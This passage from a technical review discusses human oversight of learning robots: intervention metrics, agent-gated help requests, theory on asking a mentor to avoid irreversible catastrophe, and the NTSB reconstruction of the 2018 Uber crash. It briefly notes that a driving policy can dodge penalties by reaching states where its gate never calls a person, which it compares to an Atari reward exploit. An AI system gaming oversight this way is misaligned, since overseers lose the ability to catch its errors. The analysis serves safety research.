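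*Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) makes the related criticism that earlier methods treat all steps of a successful run alike, even if a person had to intervene. *ReF-HIL* (2026) applies a separate correction to up to ten of the robot's steps before each takeover.

### Thirteen hours of espresso

Amin and colleagues tested the resulting model, $\pi^*_{0.6}$, on folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso. They compared it with a version that had the same pre-training and demonstrations but had not learned from its own work. On espresso and on a varied mix of laundry, the added experience more than doubled the number of successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Success rates reached 90% or more on everything except the varied laundry. The company also had the robot make espresso drinks for 13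 hours straight and fold unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours.

The long runs show endurance, but the success rates come from separate timed trials. An espresso attempt counted as a failure if the robot spilled the coffee, dropped the portafilter, or took more than 200 seconds. In box assembly, most failures were timeouts. A robot could therefore halve its failure rate mainly by working faster, while spilling just as often.

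It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from people. The tasks used different mixtures of data:

| Task | Autonomous runs | Runs with corrections | Change with this data |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 300 per round, two rounds | None | Throughput up 50% |
| Box assembly | 600 per round, two rounds | 360 per round | Throughput fell, then doubled |
| Varied laundry | 450 | 287 | Throughput more than doubled |
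| Espresso | 414 | 429 | Throughput more than doubled |

The T-shirt task shows that a robot can become faster through practice alone. People could hardly have helped, because the robot was approaching the expert's speed and had become difficult to correct. For the other three tasks, Amin and colleagues have no comparison without corrections, so we don't know how much people helped.

In another test, the robot learned to fold a shirt with the collar facing up and succeeded 97% of the time. Amin and colleagues describe this in the main text as learning without any intervention data, but their appendix lists 658 runs with corrections for the same test, so it is unclear whether the robot learned without corrections.

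They think corrections fix large mistakes and help the robot discover things it would not otherwise try, while practice refines the details. They point out that a takeover disrupts the task, that even experts correct inconsistently, and that nobody can use takeovers to make a robot slightly faster overall. This view is plausible, though the published results don't test it. If it is right, corrections matter more for safety than for throughput.

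More rounds of learning can also make a robot worse. In *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap*, Sala Sisó, Silvério and colleagues (2026) adapted RECAP to a humanoid robot that restocks bags of chips in a replica supermarket. Its success rate rose from 32% to 42% after one round and fell to 22% after the second, with 50 trials each time. The rise could easily be due to chance, but the fall is less likely to be. The robot got faster in both rounds, so anyone who measured only its speed would have missed the decline.

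Sala Sisó and colleagues suspect that the robot's own runs, about two thirds of which failed, had crowded out the demonstrations. The robot also could no longer restock several bags in a row, because the value function assigned a higher value to a finished placement than to the movements needed to go back for the next bag.

### Learning within an hour

Sirius and RECAP both collect a batch of experience before they release a new policy. In *Training in Deployment*, Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026) fit the whole cycle into a single session of less than an hour. In their system, TIDE, a learner updates the policy on separate computers while the robot works. It publishes a new version after every five successful runs, and the robot switches versions only between runs, so the policy never changes mid-movement. But the robot behaves slightly differently every few minutes, so what the supervisor has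 learned about its behavior may no longer hold.

TIDE labels actions by who made them, and has no reward model or value function. The policy plans 50 actions at a time, so the software labels each block of 50 "human" if the person made all of the actions and "policy" if the robot did. It leaves out mixed blocks. The labels don't rate the quality of the actions. When the robot works alone, the software always sets the label to "human", so the policy acts in the way it has learned to associate with people.

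In one task, the robot had to pick up a screwdriver bit and insert it into a holder. The final policy completed 80% of these steps. A policy trained without the labels completed 65%, and one that used, of the session's data, only the human blocks completed 67.5%. The robot's own actions seem to be useful training data if the policy can tell them apart from the person's.

After each run, the supervisor confirms whether the robot completed the task, and the software discards all runs that failed, timed out or were stopped. TIDE has no measure of quality, so it relies on this simple filter to keep bad behaviour out of its training data, but this means the robot can't learn from its worst mistakes. If the arm swings towards someone and the supervisor stops the run, that run contributes nothing to training, and the robot is as likely to do the same thing again. RECAP could keep such a run and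 penalise it. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that keeping only successes may bias the data.

Each final policy was tested in 20 trials per task with no takeovers. The four tasks included folding a towel, hanging a towel and packing a chain into a box. TIDE made more progress on all four than the starting policy, and more than a policy trained on extra demonstrations.

The closest competing method kept the starting policy throughout the session and trained only afterwards, on the same amount of supervised work. It completed as many trials as TIDE on the screwdriver bit, one fewer on each towel task and two fewer on the chain. Differences of one or two trials in 20 could easily be due to chance, and Gu and colleagues call the results comparable. Updating during the session gives the robot an improved policy sooner, but there is little evidence that it produces a better one.

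### Does a falling intervention rate mean a safer robot?

A robot can depend heavily on a person who is rarely in control, because a few seconds of help at the right moment can save a whole run. In the screwdriver task, the person controlled 1,432 of the 38,839 recorded frames (3.7%, or about 48 seconds in 22 minutes), and the share fell after the early part of the session. The robot still could not reliably manage alone. Its final policy scored 80%, which means that it completed between 12 and 16 of its 20 trials, since each trial has two steps.

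Gu and colleagues treat the intervention rate only as a measure of the burden on the supervisor, and caution that its fall does not by itself separate learning from other changes over time. They are right to be careful. Suppose the robot makes $m$ mistakes an hour, the supervisor catches a share $c$ of them, and each takeover lasts $\ell$ seconds. If there are no needless takeovers, the intervention rate is

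$$\frac{m \, c \, \ell}{3600}$$

and the supervisor misses $m(1-c)$ mistakes an hour. With invented numbers, here are three ways to halve the rate:

| | Mistakes per hour | Share caught | Length of takeover | Intervention rate | Missed per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 12 | 90% | 20 s | 6% | 1.2 |
| Robot improves | 6 | 90% | 20 s | 3% | 0.6 |
| Supervisor tires or trusts too much | 12 | 45% | 20 s | 3% | 6.6 |
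| Supervisor returns control sooner | 12 | 90% | 10 s | 3% | 1.2 |

The last three rows have the same intervention rate, even though a tired supervisor misses eleven times as many mistakes as an alert supervisor watching a better robot.

Supervisors in these studies changed their behaviour. Luo and colleagues deliberately intervened less as the HIL-SERL robot improved. Liu and colleagues found that takeovers in nut assembly became rarer and shorter, and interpreted this as growing trust in the robot. Their robot had improved, but people can also come to trust a robot that hasn't. TIDE's smoothed curve also leaves out failed runs, so it excludes any run ruined by a mistake the supervisor missed.

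Rates from different papers may not be comparable. Gu and colleagues pool all the frames to get their 3.7%, while *ReF-HIL* averages the rates of individual runs. If a person controls half of a 10-second run and none of a 90-second run, the pooled rate is 5% and the average is 25%.

Most of these researchers also test the final policy without a person, but these tests rarely show how much harm a failing robot does. In TIDE's tests, a run that ends in a timeout, a safety stop or any other failure gets credit for the steps already completed. A robot that stalls over a half-folded towel can therefore score the same as one that hits the table with its arm. Researchers would have to count collisions, breakages and near misses separately to compare the robots' safety, but these papers mostly report success rates, speed and human effort.

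### Takeovers that go wrong

Sirius and RECAP both assume that the person's actions are worth copying. This is often true when the person controls a simple gripper with a 3D mouse, but taking over a robot that has ten fingers can itself cause an accident.

Suppose a robot hand is holding a drill while the supervisor's own hand, in a sensor glove, rests open. When the supervisor takes over, the robot hand copies the open hand and may drop the drill. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Hand-in-the-Loop*, call this a gesture jump. Their solution is to copy only how the person's fingers have moved since the takeover at time $t_0$. If $v$ is the position of a fingertip relative to the wrist, the software looks for a robot hand position that satisfies

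$$v^{\text{robot}}(t) - v^{\text{robot}}(t_0) \approx v^{\text{human}}(t) - v^{\text{human}}(t_0)$$

so the robot hand stays still until the person moves. Compared with switching control directly, this almost eliminated the jumps and reduced grasp failures by 87.5%. The corrections were also good training material. On three long tasks, policies trained on them did 19% better on average than policies trained on the same amount of ordinary remote-control data.

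A mismatch between the two hands also contaminates the training data, because the record then includes the movements that align them. *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) describes three countermeasures: rolling the robot back a little, aligning the two poses before the takeover, and blending the commands over two seconds. These are sensible for a robot at a workbench but would take too long for a delivery robot in traffic.

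Even a smooth handover doesn't guarantee a good correction. *ROVE* (2026), from XPENG Robotics, studies a humanoid robot that a person controls with their whole body, using motion capture and a virtual-reality headset. The software pauses the robot while the person matches its pose. Skilled operators still often hesitate or pull their hands back at first, in what the researchers call the adaptation stage, because they can't feel what the robot is touching and its joints don't move quite like theirs. When the researchers trained the robot with HG-DAgger, it became hesitant too, and performed worse than a policy trained only on demonstrations.

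The paper's own method puts a large penalty at the end of the adaptation stage. Everything before the penalty, including the robot's mistake and the person's hesitation, then counts as leading to failure, and only the recovery counts as progress. This also reduces the problem of the rescued cup, because a rescue no longer makes the moments before it look successful.

The value function is also deliberately optimistic. Suppose half of the recorded recoveries from some position take 100 steps and half take 300. An ordinary value function would predict the average, −200. A setting in ROVE's training formula, $\tau$, gives more weight to the better outcomes, and with $\tau$ at 0.9 the prediction would be −120. A slow, hesitant recovery then scores well below the prediction, and the software can label it negative even though a person performed it.

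Over three rounds, the success rate rose from 45% to 80% at erasing a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread into a toaster. The placement of the penalty may matter. In one variant of the whiteboard test, moving it to the start of the takeover lowered the success rate from 65% to 50%, but with 20 trials each, that is a difference of only three successes.

### A correction as a preference

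A supervisor who pulls a robot arm away from danger may have no idea how to finish the task. Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, therefore treat a takeover as a comparison. The person's action $a_p$ was better than the action $a_w$ that the robot proposed in the same state, but it may not have been the best one. Their method trains the policy's current action $\tilde{a}$ to reduce

$$\beta(s)\,\bigl(\lVert \tilde{a} - a_p \rVert - \lVert \tilde{a} - a_w \rVert\bigr)$$

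which moves it towards the person's action and away from the rejected one. Alongside this, the robot learns from an ordinary reward for completing the task.

The gate $\beta(s)$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the comparison counts in each state. In states where the person took over, the gate's training target is higher the more the person's action outscores the robot's current one, so an old correction loses influence if the robot has since found a better action. In other states the target is 0, so corrections don't carry over to unrelated situations.

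The researchers compared the methods on a real robot arm, with no person intervening in the final tests. In a further experiment with the sandbag, the supervisor only moved the arm out of danger and did not bring it closer to completing the task:

| Method | Pushing a ball | Moving a sandbag | Sandbag, after corrections that only avoid danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 26% | 12% | Not reported |
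| HIL-SERL | 36% | 16% | Not reported |
| SiLRI, which partly imitates corrections | 46% | 66% | 30% |
| OHP-RL | 70% | 68% | 52% |

SiLRI and OHP-RL had almost equal success rates on the sandbag when the supervisor gave helpful corrections. When the corrections only avoided danger, SiLRI's success rate fell by more than half and OHP-RL's by about a quarter. This difference matters for deployment because many supervisors will not be able to do the robot's job. HIL-SERL scored low here after reaching 100% on its creators' own tasks, which shows how much these results depend on the task and on who sets up the comparison.

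In a simpler task, the robot had to press a bell. It should press from above, because a sideways approach can tip the bell over. Policies trained without the preferences tended to rush in and often moved sideways close to the bell. OHP-RL and two competing methods all pressed the bell successfully in every trial, but their success rates did not measure how safely they approached it. The preferences could not replace the task reward, and success on the bell fell from 100% to 34% when Mo and colleagues removed that reward.

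## Agents that decide when to ask for help

Most of the systems described so far need one supervisor per robot because they use human-gated control, in which the person decides when to take over. Under agent-gated control, the system decides when to call the person, who can do other work or supervise other robots in the meantime. This saves a lot of human time, but it removes the safeguard of having someone watching who may notice a mistake that the robot has failed to recognise.

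### When to ask and when to hand back

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that asks for help when its situation is unfamiliar or likely to end in failure. The robot measures unfamiliarity by how much several networks disagree about the action, similar to how HG-DAgger measures its learner's uncertainty.

Familiar situations can be difficult too. A robot that has to thread a ring over a peg may have seen the peg many times and still jam the ring against it. A value function therefore estimates the chance that the robot will finish the task if it takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ and then follows its own policy:

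$$Q(s_t,a_t) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t'=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{t'-t}\,\mathbb{1}_{\mathcal{G}}(s_{t'})\Bigr]$$

Here $\mathbb{1}_{\mathcal{G}}$ is 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is the usual discount factor. The risk is $1-Q$.

The robot calls the person when novelty exceeds a threshold $\delta_h$ or risk exceeds a threshold $\beta_h$. While the person is in control, the software compares the person's actions with those the robot would have taken. It returns control to the robot once the actions are close and the risk is below $\beta_r$, which is lower than $\beta_h$ so that control doesn't keep switching back and forth.

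The supervisor chooses only a budget, which is the share of time steps at which the robot should ask for help, and these thresholds are calculated from it. With a budget of 1%, $\beta_h$ is the level of risk that only 1% of the states visited so far exceed, and $\delta_h$ is the equivalent for novelty. In a simulated test with this budget, novelty triggered a request for help at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%.

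Setting the thresholds from a budget of calls is convenient, but it makes the number of calls depend on the supervisor's time instead of the danger. If roadworks make a tenth of a delivery robot's route hazardous, the hazardous states enter the record, the thresholds rise, and the robot goes back to asking for help in roughly the worst 1% of cases. Hoque and colleagues suggest lowering the budget at night, when fewer operators may be available, but a delivery robot would then ask for less help in the dark.

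They tested the finished policies on the ring task, first alone and then with a person on call:

| Training method | Who decides when to intervene | Successes alone | Successes with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | No interventions | 24 of 100 | Not tested |
| HG-DAgger | Person | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | Robot | 49 of 100 | 12 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | Robot | 49 of 100 | 18 of 20 |
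| ThriftyDAgger | Robot | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 |

Both measures matter. The version without novelty failed in 8 of 20 runs even though help was available, and it asked for help only once in every three successful runs. The full version never failed when a person was available to help, but it failed in more than a quarter of its runs alone. In training, it also needed more human actions than HG-DAgger, about 44 per successful run compared with 20, because each intervention lasted longer.

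### One person, several robots

Hoque and colleagues then asked ten people to supervise three simulated robots at once. With the agent-gated methods, the participants played a card-matching game until a robot asked for help, but with HG-DAgger they had no game and watched all three robots. SafeDAgger, an earlier method, asks for help when it predicts that the person would act very differently from the robot. LazyDAgger is a version of SafeDAgger with longer interventions.

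| Method | Interventions | Tasks completed | Card pairs found | Steps each robot spent waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 5.1 | No game | Not reported |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 | 38 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 5.1 | 20.9 | 37 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 9.2 | 33.0 | 26 |

With ThriftyDAgger, people got 80% more work out of three simulated robots than when they watched them constantly, and they also played cards. Watching three robots at once is evidently hard. But nothing in the simulation could get hurt, and a robot that needed help could stop. Each robot spent about 26 of the 350 steps waiting. Waiting would be much more serious for a delivery robot halfway across a road.

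Waiting times grow quickly as a fleet gets larger. Suppose each robot calls three times an hour at random moments, and each call takes the only operator exactly 40 seconds. If calls fill a share $\rho$ of the operator's time, the average wait is roughly

$$40 \times \frac{\rho}{2(1-\rho)} \text{ seconds}$$

With 10 robots, the operator is busy a third of the time and a robot waits about 10 seconds for help. With 20 robots the wait is 40 seconds, and with 27 it is three minutes, although the operator is still free a tenth of the time. A company that wants short waits therefore has to pay operators for some idle time.

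Fleets also need a rule for which robot gets help first. *ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) uses a queue that gives the earliest request to any free operator. This treats all requests equally, so a robot stuck in the road can wait behind one that got stuck on the pavement earlier. Sorting the queue by urgency would be safer if the software could estimate urgency reliably.

In ARMADA, a failure detector decides when a robot should join the queue for human help. It measures how far the robot's observations so far in the current run are from those in the closest successful demonstration. If the distance exceeds almost all those recorded in earlier successful runs, the robot calls for help. It then retraces its movements to an earlier point while a person puts the objects back. Without this reset, a robot that had tipped over a cup of marbles, for example, could not finish pouring them.

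Yu and colleagues ran three rounds of work on four real tasks, such as hanging up a mug and folding a towel, and retrained the robots between rounds. The intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for Sirius, which needs a full-time supervisor. Part of this difference arose because rewinding required extra human work in the first round, so the rate started higher. But the success rate also rose more than four times as much as with Sirius, so the robots seem to have learned more from the help. Resetting the scene works well for objects such as mugs and marbles, but it doesn't help after an accident with a cyclist.

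The detector's average accuracy was nearly 95%, with failed and successful runs weighted equally. In a more detailed comparison on two of the tasks, it flagged 98% of failures with the marbles but only 78% with the mug. A warning counts as correct if it comes at any point in a failed run, so these figures are weak evidence of whether anyone would have had time to help. Yu and colleagues show one warning that came well after the first mistake, and they acknowledge that the detector reacts only once the robot has gone off course.

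### Teaching the gate

A gate that measures novelty can miss danger, because a dangerous situation may be familiar. In *Policy Optimization Under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, Xue, An and Yan describe a simulated car pointing in the wrong direction. A gate based on uncertainty was unlikely to call for help, and they note that uncertainty about a dangerous place fades after a few visits. Another gate, which imitated a person's past takeovers, called for help while the car was driving properly, probably because the person had been overcautious near obstacles.

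AGSA has a gate that decides when to call a person for help, and it trains the gate on people's opinions of its calls. After each call, the person says whether it was justified, drives for a few steps, and says whether this intervention went better than the previous one. A reward model learns from these comparisons. The gate's value function combines both kinds of feedback over the long term, and the gate calls whenever calling has a higher value than not calling. The driving policy never copies the person, who may drive badly. The policy loses a point for the step before each call, as in RLIF, except that the gate triggers the penalty.

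College students with little or no experience of the MetaDrive simulator tested the system, with random delays added to imitate remote control. Each method had 20,000 steps of training. The safety cost counts collisions and departures from the road.

| Method | Steps involving a person | Safety cost in training | Trips completed alone | Safety cost per trip alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy Value Propagation | 100% | 64 | 17% | 6.05 |
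| RLIF | 100% | 63 | 19% | 3.90 |
| Imitating past takeovers | 47% | 66 | 0% | 1.92 |
| AGSA | 39.5% | 51 | 40% | 5.78 |

AGSA had the lowest safety cost in training and took the least human time. After training, its car completed twice as many trips as the RLIF car but had a higher safety cost per trip. Much of that difference came from driving further, as the safety cost per 100 points of return was about 2.2 for AGSA and 2.3 for RLIF. The better gate made training safer but didn't make the trained car noticeably safer for the distance it covered.

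People judge only the gate's requests for help, so it gets no human feedback on whether it should have asked at other steps. At those steps, it can learn only from the reward model, which Xue and colleagues trained on the person's own driving and found did not carry over well to the situations the agent gets into. The driving policy, meanwhile, can avoid penalties by reaching any state where the gate doesn't ask for help, whether or not that state is safe. The Atari agent that found the top corner of Road Runner had the same kind of incentive.

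Xue and colleagues prove that the person and the agent together get at least as much total reward as the better of the two would alone, minus $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's largest error. The subtracted term can be large even when $\varepsilon$ is small. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99 and rewards of at most 1 per step, an error of 0.005 makes it 100, the most any policy could get.

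Participants reported less anxiety with AGSA than with RLIF (2.0 versus 4.3 on a five-point scale). Xue and colleagues attribute this partly to participants no longer being directly responsible for safety violations, but someone would have to be responsible for them in a real deployment.

Requests for help can also go to other software, which saves human time. In October 2026, Deng and colleagues introduced UniIntervene++, an extension of their earlier system for robot arms. Its scheduler chooses among the learning policy, a controller that steers the arm back towards a recorded demonstration, and a programmed routine for the task. Across five real tasks, people controlled only 0.77% of training steps, compared with 18.84% for the earlier system and 54.03% for HIL-SERL. UniIntervene++ also had the highest average success rate, at 89.67%.

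Some form of intervention was still active for 56% of the robots' training steps, and nearly all of it was automatic. The system regularly switches the help off for a short stretch to test what the policy can do alone. It lengthens the stretch after repeated passes and shortens it after safety failures. This also gives the policy practice that it would miss if the robot were always closely guarded. On a ring-moving task, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% as its success rate without help rose from 0% to 88%.

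But the scheduler's reward is the task reward minus penalties for using help and for taking too long, with no separate term for danger. Deng and colleagues keep a person as an external safety override, and they report that people took over mainly early in training, when the policy might enter unsafe states. Like any intervention rate, the 0.77% figure excludes the time people spent watching.

### The calls that never come

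In *When, Where, and What to Correct*, Singh, Caniot and colleagues (2026) measured how often a learned gate recognises the moments when people step in. The gate switches on a small automatic correction to an otherwise fixed robot policy, rather than calling a person. They trained it on the five states before each human correction, because once a correction has begun, the person has already changed the situation. In ten runs without a person, their gate switched on in all ten, while a gate trained on states during corrections never did. With the automatic corrections, average success on three precise tasks rose from 33% to 75%.

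In a task that involved inserting a marker into a groove, the gate recognised 17 of the 36 human corrections that the researchers had held out of training. It had learned something, since it rated a state from just before a correction as more urgent than an ordinary state about 85% of the time. But only 3.7% of states came just before a correction, and picking out nearly all of these rare states is much harder than ranking states fairly well.

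The threshold also contributed. Singh and colleagues chose the one with the largest gap between the share of true moments caught and the share of ordinary states flagged, which treats the two error rates as equally bad. That is sensible when the gate switches on a gentle correction. If the gate instead called a person to prevent an accident, designers should set the threshold much lower, as Saunders and colleagues did with their Blocker. A lower threshold would cause more false alarms. Averaged over possible thresholds, only about 14% of this gate's alarms would be right.

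After a miss in this experiment, the robot carried on with its original policy, which sometimes succeeded, and some of the human corrections may have been unnecessary. But if the same gate were the only way to call for help, it would not call anyone at 19 of the 36 moments when a human observer thought the robot needed it.

A few missed calls for help can do a lot of damage. Suppose a delivery robot makes 10,000 decisions a month, and only one of them, whether to enter a flooded underpass, can cause serious harm. Entering destroys the robot. On its own, the robot enters 50% of the time, while a person on call would always stop it. A gate that never calls the person is correct on 99.99% of decisions, but the robot has a 50% chance of being destroyed each month. A gate that catches 17 out of 36 such dangerous moments cuts this to 26%, which still leaves the robot only a 5% chance of surviving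 ten months. To raise that ten-month survival chance to 99%, the gate would have to catch about 99.8% of the dangerous moments.

The harm from failing to ask for help depends on whether anyone can undo the resulting mistake. Suppose the robot earns one point for each of its 10,000 decisions in a month and drives into water halfway through. If a passer-by can push it out and it loses only one point, it finishes with 9,999. If the water destroys it, it finishes with 5,000. A longer run of safe driving doesn't reduce the proportion lost, because a robot destroyed halfway through a million decisions still loses half the points.

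An alternative is to keep a person watching and make mistakes easier to anticipate. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give the operator a headset that shows the arm's planned path for the next 1.5 seconds. With the same number of correction episodes, one type of policy averaged 70.3% success with this method and 44.0% with HG-DAgger. The method requires a full-time operator for each robot.

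### Why an agent has to keep asking

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses a simple example to show why no agent can learn to avoid irreversible errors by itself. In one world, action $a$ earns 1 point every time, while action $b$ leads to a trap where the agent earns nothing forever. In a second world, the actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in can find out only by trying an action, and whichever action it tries leads to the trap in one of the worlds. Standard learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that the environment has no traps, or that someone resets the agent after each attempt.

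Suppose the agent can ask an advisor who never enters traps. If it asks once and sees the advisor choose $a$, it can conclude that it is in the first world, because the advisor would never choose $a$ in the second. It can then choose $a$ forever without asking again.

One answer is enough here because there are only two possible worlds. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that in general no such saving is possible. In their model, $\mu_t$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at step $t$ if none has happened yet, so the chance of getting through all $T$ steps is the product of these numbers. The agent's regret is the mentor's product minus its own:

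$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, \text{mentor's action}) - \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, \text{agent's action})$$

where $x_t$ is the situation at step $t$. The theorem states that if the agent's rate of asking falls to zero as $T$ grows, its regret in the worst case rises to 1. The mentor is then certain to avoid catastrophe and the agent is almost certain to cause one.

The proof uses a world in which old answers never cover enough of the new situations. Each situation is a point on a line divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions carries no risk and the other carries an average 1 in 40,000 risk of catastrophe. The safe action varies at random between sections, so an answer in one section reveals nothing about the others. Over a million steps, an agent that asks 1,000 times can learn the safe action in at most 1,000 sections. Elsewhere it has to guess, and it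 takes the wrong action about 450,000 times. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about $e^{-11.25}$, or 1 in 77,000.

Asking for help 10,000 times could be enough in this world, but not in one with 100,000 sections. Although each wrong action there is ten times less risky, the agent still has only about a 32% chance of avoiding catastrophe. However slowly the agent's rate of asking falls towards zero, some worlds produce unfamiliar sections faster than the agent asks about them.

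### What lets the requests become rare

A guarantee is possible if the range of right answers is limited. Kosoy assumes a finite number of states and a finite list of possible worlds, including the real one. The agent regularly picks a world according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks every world it still considers plausible. If the advisor would never take that action in one of them, the agent delegates the step to the advisor.

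The advisor must never enter a trap and must have at least a small chance of taking the best action in each state. Under these conditions, an agent that plans over a horizon of $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$ steps has total regret of order $H^{3/4}$ and makes a number of requests of order $H^{1/4}$. For a horizon of 100 million steps, that means a loss of about 1% and about 100 requests, before multiplying by constants that grow quickly with the number of possible worlds. Kosoy measures regret against the best policy, so the agent can end up performing much better than its advisor. The agent still has a small risk of entering a trap, because it discards worlds that it considers very unlikely and one of them may be real.

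Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many situations. They replace the list of worlds with two other assumptions. The first, local generalisation, is that advice carries over to similar situations. If the mentor's action in situation $x'$ is $\pi^m(x')$, then using it in $x$ instead of the mentor's action there costs at most a constant times the distance:

$$\bigl|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\bigr| \le L\,\lVert x - x'\rVert$$

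The first assumption holds even in the world with thousands of sections, so it is not enough alone. The second assumption is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of situations for which the class contains a policy matching every possible pattern of answers. The VC dimension must be finite, and the situations the agent encounters must not concentrate too heavily in a few places. This condition on the situations is unnecessary if the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter measure.

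The agent keeps a weighted collection of candidate policies. At occasional random times, it asks the mentor what to do and lowers the weight of the policies that disagree. It also asks before taking any action that it hasn't seen the mentor choose in a sufficiently similar situation. The random questions keep mistakes rare, and the similarity check limits the harm from each one. As $T$ grows, the agent's rate of asking and its total extra chance of catastrophe compared with the mentor both fall to zero. The flooded underpass example shows why the total matters.

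Avoiding catastrophe is easy for a robot that never leaves the depot, so a useful agent also has to earn reward. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result to agents whose actions permanently affect where they can go next. They run the mentor and the agent separately from the same start and compare their total reward. The agent's shortfall has two parts: it may have ended up in worse situations, and it may have acted worse in the situations it reached. The same algorithm keeps both small. Over $T$ steps, with situations that $n$ numbers describe, the regret and the number of requests both grow roughly as

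$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

so the average loss and the rate of asking fall to zero even though some errors are permanent.

This comparison is demanding because the runs are separate. Many earlier guarantees measure the agent only against what is possible from its current position, so a robot at the bottom of a river counts as successful if it does as well as anyone could from there. Plaut and colleagues say this is true of the reward guarantees in Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), which also gives the agent a mentor. They add that most such work focuses only on safety.

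The guarantee is extremely slow to take effect. The table leaves out constants and shows only how the bound on the rate of asking depends on $n$:

| Numbers needed to describe a situation | Rate of asking after a million steps | Steps until the rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | $10^8$ |
| 2 | 10% | $10^{12}$ |
| 10 | 53% | $10^{44}$ |

At one step per second, $10^{12}$ steps take about 32,000 years, and a camera image contains far more than two numbers. These are upper limits, so a real agent might need much less help. Plaut and colleagues call their bounds "only barely sublinear" when $n$ is large, and suggest that an initial set of recorded examples could improve them considerably. The theorem shows that an agent can in principle become self-sufficient without a fatal error, but it doesn't give engineers a practical schedule for withdrawing the supervisor.

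### How good the mentor has to be

The guarantees also depend on the mentor who answers. Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that the agent will perform nearly as well as its mentor, so if the mentor would cause a fatal accident in 5% of years, the agent may too. They argue that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if none exists, it may be better to avoid the application.

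Kosoy's agent is more vulnerable to advisor mistakes because it treats anything the advisor does as proof that the action is safe. A single mistake can make the agent rule out the true model of its environment and become confident that a trap is harmless. Plaut and colleagues' model also assumes a mentor with one fixed policy, which doesn't describe two operators who work different shifts and disagree about when to cross a road.

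In all these models, as in the Atari experiments, each action can wait for a person's answer, but traffic keeps moving while a robot waits. If the operator takes ten seconds to respond, the robot has to recognise the danger ten seconds early, while it can still wait safely. This is harder to learn than asking for help with no time limit.

Local generalisation is the hardest assumption to check. Two pictures of the same kerb may look almost identical even though one road is dry and the other has a thin layer of ice, so "cross now" is good advice for only one of them. Plaut and colleagues reply that a good description of the situation would place the two cases far apart. Their agent doesn't need to know that description, but it needs to measure the distance between situations perfectly. They compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which they call a major open problem.

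## Supervisors who miss errors: safety drivers and approval prompts

An override works only if the supervisor notices the danger in time, and people who watch a mostly reliable machine often don't. On the evening of 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, a test car from Uber's self-driving division, with a safety driver behind the wheel, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

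### Six seconds in Tempe

The car was travelling at 44 mph when its radar first detected the woman. Its data log and a camera facing the driver give this sequence:

| Seconds before impact | The car's software | The driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Had not detected the woman | Looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detected the woman and classed her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switched between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle", and never predicted that she would enter the car's path | Looking down |
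| 1.5 | Classed her as an unknown object partly in its lane and planned to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognised an emergency and began to withhold braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still withholding braking | Looked up |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Gave up control | Began to steer, at 39 mph |

Each time the software reclassified the woman, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

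Uber's design left the driver as the main safeguard in an emergency. Uber was worried about false alarms, so it designed the software to wait one second when only very hard braking could avoid a collision. The delay was meant to let the software check the hazard or the driver take over, but the software didn't alert the driver when it began. If the strongest braking the software was allowed to use could no longer prevent the crash, it slowed the car gradually instead of braking hard to soften the impact. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving, because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other.

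The safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and glanced down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to respond, which was probably enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to monitor an automated system poorly, usually because it rarely fails.

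Uber had made such a lapse more likely. About five months earlier, it had removed the second employee from each car. That employee logged events from the passenger seat and could also have spotted hazards. Cameras filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings.

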